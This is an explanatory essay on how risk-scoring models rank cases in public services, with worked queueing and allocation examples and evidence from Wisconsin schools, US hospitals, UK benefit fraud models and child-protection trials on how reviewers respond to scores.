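Two households may have the same recorded income, size and address even though one has just lost its cash earnings. A model that uses only these records has to give both the same score. Statisticians call the variation that remains among cases with identical records aleatoric uncertainty. A larger training set or a better algorithm cannot remove it, but new information about each household can, and one way to get that information is to visit them.

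Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, work out how a programme should divide its money between giving help and checking who needs it. In their set-up, staff first check some people and help those in need, then give the remaining help to the unchecked people with the highest scores. The researchers prove that the best plan divides the ranking into three bands. The top band gets help without a check, the middle band gets a check first, and the bottom band gets neither. The middle band lies around the point where the help would run out if nobody were checked.

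The boundary between the top two bands depends only on prices:

- help without a check if risk is above 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of the help)

If a check costs $20 and the help costs $100, the boundary is a risk of 80%. At that level a check has a one-in-five chance of saving $100, so on average it saves exactly what it costs. The same prices give the average cost of reaching one person who is really in need:

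| Risk | Help without a check | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 | $122 |
| 80% | $125 | $125 |
| 50% | $200 | $140 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $300 |

Suppose the programme has $10,000, and its list starts with 50 people at 90% risk, followed by 100 people at 50%. If it chooses people by score alone, it can help 100, of whom about 70 are in need. If it helps the first 50 directly and spends the other $5,000 on checking the next people and helping those confirmed to be in need, it helps about 81 people in need. With a larger budget, it would check people further down the list. A programme should not check anyone if it cannot afford to help everyone above the boundary, or if a check costs as much as the help itself.

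The researchers tried the plan on landmine clearance in Granada, a rural municipality in Colombia where about 10% of the land parcels contained explosives. If a team had enough capacity to clear 10% of the parcels and followed the best-performing model's scores, about 37% of the parcels it chose would have been contaminated. Checking another 10% of parcels first raised this share, called precision, to 70% with the best choice of parcels to check. Checking parcels just below the original cut-off raised it to 57%. In a comparison using a simpler model, random checks raised precision only from 35% to 39%. In a second test, which used US census data to identify people with incomes below $50,000, well-placed checks raised precision from 65% to 80%.

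These tests held the amount of help fixed and added checks on top, so they show what checks can achieve but leave out the help that the same money could have bought. They also assume that a check always reveals the truth. The pricing rule counts an error only as wasted help and ignores the harm of a wrongful accusation or a stopped payment, so it is a reasonable guide for handing out cash or clearing mines. It is a poor reason to let the highest scores trigger a penalty, and the cases at the top of a ranked review list would still need review.

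### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

Better predictions and more reviews both do little good if the people they identify don't get help that works. In 2012, Wisconsin's education department introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's record for about 215,000 students.

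The system predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores understated most students' chances, but they generally put students in the right order. The order was less fair between racial groups, since white students tended to rank as higher risk than non-white students who were equally likely to graduate.

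The researchers tested whether a high-risk label helped students by comparing those scoring just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line would show the label's effect. They estimated that the label raised graduation by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. A true gain of 5 points would be large, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the line to be compared, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far from the line, including those at the greatest risk.

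One possible reason for the uncertain result is that schools got no extra tutors or counsellors for the students who were labelled. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk students but did not require it. Liu and colleagues add that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. About two thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores, so failure to look at them is at most part of the explanation.

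Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores to find the right students. They trained one model on everything known about each student and a second only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of students that the full model ranked most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model. Because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by wealth, knowing a student's school provides much of the information. Five schools, out of more than 500, produced a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting by school or district also offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes", and a state can indeed give a school more money or smaller classes.

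The claim that the two models are equally useful assumes that the help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same amount, say 5 percentage points. It would then do as much good for the school-level model's group, with a 68% on-time graduation rate, as for the full model's group, with 61%. But if the aim is to find future dropouts, the full model is clearly better. Of the students it selects, 39% will not graduate on time, compared with 32% for the school-level model, so it finds about a fifth more of them. The school-level model also misses struggling students in good schools.

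The result may not carry over to other services either. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites a 2025 study by Mashiat and colleagues in which eviction-prevention outreach worked substantially better when staff targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods. A service should probably run the same comparison on its own past records before it pays for more data about each person.

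## What happens to the cases near the bottom of the list?

In the 10,000-case example, staff leave 9,800 cases unread each week. A better model would not change that number, and 100 extra reviews would lower it by about 1%. Staff will review some of the unread cases in a later week and never review others, depending mostly on how fast new cases arrive.

### Who waits longer when someone else goes first

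Suppose one reviewer can finish 10 cases a day on average and 9 new ones arrive. The reviewer has a tenth of the day to spare, yet a queue still forms, because cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others. Three may come in while the reviewer is busy with a long one, and a quiet hour the day before does nothing to help. In the simplest textbook model of such a queue, the average wait before a review starts depends only on capacity and arrivals:

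- share of capacity in use = 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9
- average wait = 0.9 ÷ (10 − 9) = 0.90 days

Now suppose a model marks 10% of cases as urgent, and the reviewer always takes these first but never breaks off a review to do so. A new urgent case has to wait only for the review in progress, which has 0.09 days left on average (counting the times when the reviewer is free), and for any urgent cases already in the queue. Urgent cases use 9% of capacity, so the waits are:

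- urgent cases: 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.09) = 0.10 days
- all other cases: 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.99 days

The average over all cases is still 0.90 days. Each urgent case gains 0.80 days, and the nine other cases that arrive with it lose about 0.09 days each, which adds up to the same amount. That is a good trade if the model has picked the right cases, but it gets worse as the urgent group grows:

| Share of cases marked urgent | Urgent wait (days) | Other wait (days) | Average wait (days) |
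|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4.74 | 0.90 |

If a cautious service marks nine in ten cases as urgent, those cases therefore benefit modestly, while the remaining tenth wait five times as long as before. Ranking lowers the average wait only if the cases at the front are also quicker to review. Extra capacity always lowers it. Even without ranking, a reviewer who could finish 11 cases a day instead of 10 would cut the average wait from 0.90 days to 0.41.

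The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to set priorities of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can write to their case managers through an online journal. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the model uses the words in each message to predict whether it may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. Few people would object if a message about a change of address waited slightly longer so that someone in danger could get a faster answer.

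### When more cases arrive than staff can review

If 11 cases arrive a day and the reviewer still finishes 10, the average wait keeps growing. Only 1.1 of the cases arriving each day are urgent, and their wait rises from 0.10 days to about 0.11, so a manager who watched only that wait would hardly notice a problem. The other 9.9 cases a day share the remaining 8.9 reviews, so their queue grows by one case a day, or about 250 in a working year.

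Whether and when a person gets a review depends on how the reviewer picks from the growing queue. If the reviewer takes the oldest non-urgent case first, everyone gets a review eventually, but the wait is about 28 working days for someone who joins after a year and about 56 for someone who joins after two. If the reviewer sorts the whole queue by score, most people wait a short time, but roughly the lowest-scoring eleventh never get a review, which computer scientists call starvation. The service has in effect refused these people, whether or not the law would call that a decision, and has probably not told them.

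One remedy is to let priority rise with waiting time. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and each case gains 2 points for every day in the queue. A case that starts at 20 ties with a new case at 80 after 30 days, and no case that arrives more than 40 days later can overtake it. Two cases already in the queue gain points at the same rate, so their order never changes. A high score then gives a case a fixed head start, and the service can decide openly how many days that should be.

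A service can also move a case to the front after a maximum wait, say 20 working days, whatever its score. Or it can reserve some reviews for older cases, for example by choosing nine cases a day by score and then reviewing the oldest unread case as the tenth.

All three remedies work well when staff can keep up with arrivals over the long run. When they cannot, each remedy leaves some cases delayed or unread. Priority that rises with time spreads the delay over all cases, including urgent ones. A maximum wait can be met at first, but in the example the wait for non-urgent cases reaches 20 days after about 180 working days. From then on, overdue cases take up almost all of the reviewer's time, and urgent ones wait behind them. Reserved places protect the other nine reviews, but one case a day still goes unread. A service in this position has to add staff, accept fewer cases or tell some people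 that nobody will review theirs. A maximum wait is useful here mainly as a warning, because a breach shows that staff can't keep up with arrivals.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Low-ranked cases are also missing from the evidence about how well the ranking works. After a week in the 10,000-case example, the service knows that 40 of the 200 cases it reviewed were serious, but it doesn't know how many of the other 9,800 were. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision to review a case also determines whether anyone learns its outcome (its "label").

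Developers have two easy ways to retrain the model, and both are bad. They can train it only on the 200 reviewed cases, but those all had high scores, so its predictions for everyone else would be guesses. Or they can label every unreviewed case "not serious", which mislabels 60 serious cases. The base rate then appears to be 0.4% instead of 1%, and recall appears to be 100%, because the only serious cases on record are those that scored high enough to be reviewed.

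An early mistake can then sustain itself. If a tax authority has rarely audited market traders, its records contain few traders with errors, and a model trained on those records will give traders low scores. Staff therefore audit even fewer traders and find even fewer errors, and the next model is trained on those results. Retraining on the same kind of record will not correct this.

Some services avoid most of the problem because another institution records the outcome for everyone. Johnson County can see who returned to jail whether or not its outreach team called them, and Wisconsin knows which of its students graduated. In fraud, tax and child protection work, agencies usually learn the outcome only if someone investigates. A complaint or an emergency may later reveal a missed case, but by then the harm has often happened, and people who never complain remain unnoticed.

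### The price of 20 random reviews a week

The direct solution is to review some low-ranked cases chosen at random. Suppose the service gives 20 of its 200 weekly places to cases below the cut-off. About 0.6% of those cases are serious, so the service would find about six in 1,040 random reviews a year.

Staff would have found many more serious cases if they had used the same 20 places for the cases ranked 181 to 200. If 10% of those are serious, the service gives up two a week, or about 100 a year, to find six others. It was finding about 2,080 a year, so the sample reduces that number by roughly 5%. That is a heavy loss for a child protection agency, and managers who look only at the number of cases found will want to cancel the sample within months.

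The random sample lets the service estimate how many serious cases its list misses. If six of 1,040 sampled cases are serious, the 9,800 unlisted cases contain between about 20 and 125 serious ones (a 95% confidence interval), so the list catches between a quarter and two thirds of the total. This range is wide, but without the sample the service could not rule out that it was missing thousands. After four years at the same rate, the range would narrow to between about 40 and 90. The sample also provides some unbiased examples from the bottom of the list for the next model.

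A service can learn more from the same 20 places by filling more of them with cases from just below the cut-off, where serious cases are more common, provided that it weights the results by each case's chance of selection. The final selection still has to be random, because if staff pick the files that look interesting, the sample will reflect their hunches.

DWP measures benefit fraud and error by reviewing a national random sample of claims. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* reports a sample of around 12,900 claims, only 0.05% of the total. The accuracy of such a sample depends on how many claims staff review and hardly at all on their share of the total. This kind of measurement allows the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) to report that the estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell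 from 12.4% to 9.7% in a year. Part of the burden falls on the people sampled, who have to produce tenancy agreements and bank details although nobody suspects them of anything.

### A health score that predicted spending

A random sample helps only if reviewers measure the right thing. The best-known list built on the wrong measure comes from American hospitals in the 2010s. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that a large teaching hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme. The programme gave people with complex illnesses support such as specially trained nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

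The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who saw the score with other information and considered whether the patient would benefit. Patients below the 55th percentile were not referred for this review.

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Unlike most outsiders who study a commercial model, they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, so they could compare how ill patients with the same score were. Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same place on the list. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients.

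The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as travel, time off work and distrust of doctors, and to differences in how doctors treat patients. Patients who got less care than they needed cost less, so the model gave them lower scores and the hospital was less likely to offer them help getting care.

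Cost records cover every insured patient, while outcomes are missing for unreviewed cases. The effect on the list is much the same, though, because records of services delivered contain little information about people the services failed to reach. The hospital would have found the error if nurses had assessed the health of a random sample of low-scoring patients, but not if it had only added up those patients' bills.

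The researchers estimated the effect on the list by simulating a rule that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

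The developer of the score then repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The change required no new data about patients and no additional places in the programme.

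### How the UK chooses benefit claims to check

People who claim Universal Credit wait weeks for their first payment, and those who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance, which they repay later. DWP used to require everyone to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that in the first 18 months after DWP began taking requests online, it received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent ones, worth up to £147 million. In 2021 the department introduced a model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the model is used on almost a million requests a year.

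An employee reviews each request that the model rates as high-risk and decides whether to pay it. DWP pays the rest automatically, normally on the same day, unless another fraud control stops them. So applicants are better off near the bottom of this list. When staff approve a high-risk request, the median delay is one day, which can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food. Half of these people wait at least that long, and the median doesn't show how long the longest delays are.

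The department also takes precautions against some of the problems described above. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and control cases. They see no score and do not know which requests the model flagged. The control cases include a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so the department can look for fraud the model missed.

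DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the random sample, which combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half would contain fraud at the same rate as the model's referrals. DWP presumably drew the same fraction of each group or weighted the results, in which case 2.9 is precision divided by the base rate, as in the 10,000-case example. Nobody outside DWP can calculate the precision from this ratio, because the department withholds the number of requests the model refers.

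The sample also has not produced a public estimate of how much fraud gets through. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances and infers the level of fraud from wider statistics. It estimates that fraud in 2024–25 was between £0 and £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid. The model saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Trendall calculates that these refusals were under 0.2% of all requests. DWP did not say whether the savings exceed what the model has cost.

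The fairness assessment followed pressure from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The committee concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, and the department promised to publish its analysis. The assessment compares each group with a reference group on how often the model refers the group's requests to staff and how often staff then refuse those requests. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. Multiplying the two rates gives a third measure, the number of refusals per request scored.

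| Group (reference group) | Referrals | Correct referrals | Refusals per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

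The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's requests. DWP accepts that for such groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and says it will retrain the model. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP is satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness because both measures move in the same direction for each group. That test is too easy to pass, since the model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, yet referrals of couples were only 24% as likely to be correct. If the department applied the same standard of suspicion to everyone, a referral should be about equally likely to be correct in each group. Averages are an imperfect guide to this, and staff may be slower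 to refuse couples, but a gap this large suggests that the model refers couples far too readily.

By the same reasoning, the figures for non-UK nationals are less worrying than they look, since their referrals were about as reliable as those of UK nationals. Honest claimants in this group still had a heavier burden, with more than twice as many unfounded referrals per request. In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model after DWP showed it confidential evidence that nationality is not one of the model's risk factors (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That is reassuring about the inputs, but other facts in a claim can vary with nationality. The American health score left out race and still ranked Black patients lower than their illness warranted.

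Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis, because too few high-risk claimants answered the optional equality questions. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The published ratios also leave out fraud that the model missed, so they cannot show whether it misses fraud more often in some groups than in others.

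A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks Universal Credit claims already in payment. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that about 6,000 staff were working on it by March 2025. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million, or about £500 per review. One in five claims reviewed in 2024–25 was incorrect, a smaller share than DWP had expected. A better way of choosing claims could therefore spare many people a needless check.

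In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures by group. The two statements are compatible, because a case review checks whether a claim is correct and need not lead to a fraud investigation. But claimants the model selects still have to go through a review.

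Claimants can also lose out when their cases are not reviewed. *Targeted Case Review*, by the Welfare Benefits Unit, a British advice charity, explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may pay too little. If DWP trains its model mainly to find overpayments, underpaid claimants could stay near the bottom of the list, and nobody would tell them they are owed money.

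## Do people decide better when they are given a risk score?

A ranked list can put the right case in front of a reviewer who then decides it wrongly. A risk score might help the reviewer by summing up a long file, lead them to stop thinking about the case, or change nothing. The best evidence comes from child protection, where researchers have run at least three randomised trials with staff deciding real cases. Staff saw the score beside the case and made the decision themselves, so the trials tested the score's effect on judgement more than the effect of ordering a queue.

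### A trial with 4,681 children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about six social workers meet there to discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect. Each team must agree whether to screen a family in for investigation. During the trial, teams screened in about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Families that are screened out often never learn that anyone reported them.

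The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. That chance is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and leaves out the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of this history, so the score mainly saved them the work of combining it.

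From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores teams could see or one whose scores they could not. A child normally stayed in the same group if someone made another report. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Managers encouraged but did not require teams to consult the score, and the teams' notes mention it for 73% of the children whose scores they could see.

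Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report, and averaged them into a harm index.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
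| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Every measure moved in the right direction, but none of the six has a p-value below 0.05 on its own, and the index is only just below it. The index fell by about a ninth of the gap between children whom the agency later placed in foster care and those it did not.

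The paper's abstract gives a 29% fall in injury admissions, but its results table and conclusion give 21%. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, and other reasonable combinations give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. A coding error also moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores. Under a very pessimistic assumption about those children, the p-value for the index rises to 0.10. The score probably reduced harm, but the 21% estimate is not precise.

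### Better choices without more investigations

Teams that could see the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. This could happen even if the tool works, because the new allegation often matters more than the family's history, and some allegations require an investigation by law. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little.

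The teams seem to have improved their choices among families with similar scores. Children screened out by teams that had seen the score later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those screened out without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children teams sent them, up from 6%. These changes are large enough to explain the whole fall in harm.

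The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to distinguish new events from old ones. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those with words like "unclear" in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score let workers concentrate on the allegation instead of piecing together the family's history. They cannot rule out the simpler explanation that opening the tool reminded everyone to consider the history, whatever score it showed.

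Countywide averages could hide different effects on different groups. Without the score, children in each of the groups below had a higher harm index than other children. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Children | Gap in harm index without the score | Change in the gap with the score | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.97 to 0.51 |
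| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | −0.15 | −0.37 to 0.07 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.01 |
| Children in families on food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 |

The estimates imply that the score cut these gaps by 55% to 82%, but every confidence interval includes zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how their statistics software handled the calculation.

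Among children with below-average scores, teams that did not see the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Showing teams the score removed nearly all of this gap. However, some of the groups compared had as few as 23 Black children, and the version of the test that the researchers had registered in advance did not give a significant result. The finding is a good reason to run a larger trial in a county with more Black families.

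### People with the score against the score alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so it could not directly show whether the county needs the teams. The law prevented this, because it requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history and rules one out for others. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated such a group. They sorted the children in the control group by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. They then had to estimate how much harm each child would have suffered.

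| | Score would lead to an investigation | Score would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Harm as recorded | Harm as recorded, assuming the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit | Harm as recorded |

The records show what happened to a child when the team and the score agree, but the researchers have to assume the outcome when they disagree. Suppose a team left a high-scoring child alone and the child later had a harm index of 1.0. If an investigation is assumed to lower the index by 0.5, the simulation gives that child an index of 0.5. Nobody knows the true benefit, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. They also assumed that dropping the teams' investigations of lower-scoring children would hurt nobody, which favours the score.

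Even so, children did slightly better when teams had the score than in the simulation of the score alone, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This would not hold if an investigation prevented more than one standard deviation of harm, but an effect that large is unlikely, since it is about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. The score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

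A real trial could still give a different result. The simulation assumes that every investigation has the same benefit, and it tests only one rule, based on a model that has no information about the allegation. A model that used the allegation might do better on its own. The simulation's result supports keeping people in this particular process, where they have important information that the model lacks.

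A second calculation addresses whether the county should require an investigation at the highest scores. When teams could not see the score, they screened out some children with a score of 20 whose later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring an investigation might have protected them. Harm was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average among the children screened out at that score when teams could see it. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, but it suggests that showing teams the score could provide most of the gain from such a rule.

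### When scores appear only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan compared morning sessions, where the software displayed the score, with afternoon sessions, where it could not. The groups were not randomised. They found no overall reduction in investigations. Teams with access to the score screened in a smaller share of low-risk reports. The difference was about 14 percentage points in a simple comparison and 9 after the researchers allowed for differences in supervisors, dates and types of report. These teams also sent more low-risk families to a less formal assessment. Decisions on high-risk reports hardly changed, and the effects faded after the first months.

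This evidence is weaker than a trial's, and weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a "difference-in-differences" design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the tool arrived with the change in afternoon decisions. According to the discussion section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible, so the study mostly compares mornings with afternoons after the launch. The morning and afternoon sessions received different reports. Across all sessions, teams screened in 48% of morning reports and 37% of afternoon ones, so some of the estimated effects may reflect the mix of cases.

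Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals from home better than the workers' decisions did. This claim is narrow, because the model was trained to predict removal, while the workers had to decide whether a new allegation met the legal test for an investigation. Grimon and Mills judged decisions by hospital visits, which the agency does not control, and found no advantage for the score alone. Vaithianathan led development of the tool in the Colorado trial and helped lead the research programme that supported it, so results from independent researchers are especially useful.

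### What caseworkers say when the score appears

Some of those researchers also had recordings of the discussions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Teams with access to the score were supposed to form an initial view before opening it.

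When the score matched the team's view, the team moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Workers found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful because they could only investigate or not. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

Workers talked about the score most when they disagreed with it, usually to explain why it was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events and to alcohol, or did not account for help the family was already getting from another service. Some of these objections were sound, because the model did leave out the new report. Others were mistaken. For example, several workers thought a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records.

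Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a worker to contact colleagues who were already looking into the family. Both changes meant more scrutiny. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the share of scored decisions that changed is higher than two in 207, but still small. The recordings come from one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers were watching.

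The wider trial that produced these recordings also found modest effects. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Haim and Vaithianathan instead found the change among low-risk reports.

Timing may explain part of the difference between Douglas County and the county in the Grimon and Mills trial. In the trial, the team heard the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated, whereas the Douglas County team saw the score after forming an opinion, which it then defended. The counties differed in other ways too, and nobody has tested the two sequences against each other, though doing so would be cheap and useful.

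Statistics on decisions alone can't show how much a score matters. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions in Douglas County and took this to confirm that scores rarely changed minds. Grimon and Mills also found almost no association, yet the teams they studied made better choices with the score. A score can influence the questions people ask about a case without making their decisions follow the score.

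In other places staff have followed the score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. The fall is encouraging, but children in foster care may attract fewer reports simply because they no longer live at home.

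The average effect across many agencies may be small. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting these tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by around 1%. The drop was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that less abuse occurred or that investigators confirmed less of it, so confirmations are a less direct measure than hospital visits.

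### Allegheny County's first years with a score

Much of the earlier debate was about the tool Allegheny County introduced in 2016. Its first version predicted both removal from home and another report to the hotline. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it stopped predicting further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A family with a hostile neighbour, for example, might attract many reports.

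Allegheny County did not run a randomised trial. Its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) mainly compares trends before and after the launch, so other changes in the same period could be mistaken for effects of the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions and removals. Grimon and Mills say the evidence is less clear on whether children were better off.

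Some of the most useful evidence comes from a fault that the county discovered some time after the launch. The fault had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases, though most of the errors were mild. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the families, which often suggested a different level of risk from the score.

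When experienced staff leave, an office may lose the people most willing to disagree with the risk score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compares hotline workers with different amounts of experience. Less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a family for investigation, even when the score was the same. Following the score more closely is not necessarily a mistake, and the comparison does not show which group decided better.

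### The case against relying on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little checking. If reviewers have it, adding a person to the process changes who gets blamed for a decision but does little to change the decision itself. Haim and Vaithianathan looked for a mild form of this bias in the labels on their county's screen. Two families with almost the same estimated risk could get different labels, one an orange "high" and the other a red "very high". Families just over the line between those labels were more likely to be investigated, and to be investigated formally. The label itself appears to have affected decisions, although most of the other lines between categories made no difference and one had an unexpected effect in the opposite direction.

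Reviewers can also depart from a score for bad reasons. Grimon and Mills cite a 2023 study by Albright in which judges who overrode risk scores in bail decisions were less lenient towards Black defendants. Online experiments by Skeem and colleagues and by Green and Chen found that overrides differed by income and race in worrying ways. A reviewer who departs from the score half the time out of prejudice or guesswork can therefore make worse decisions than one who always follows it.

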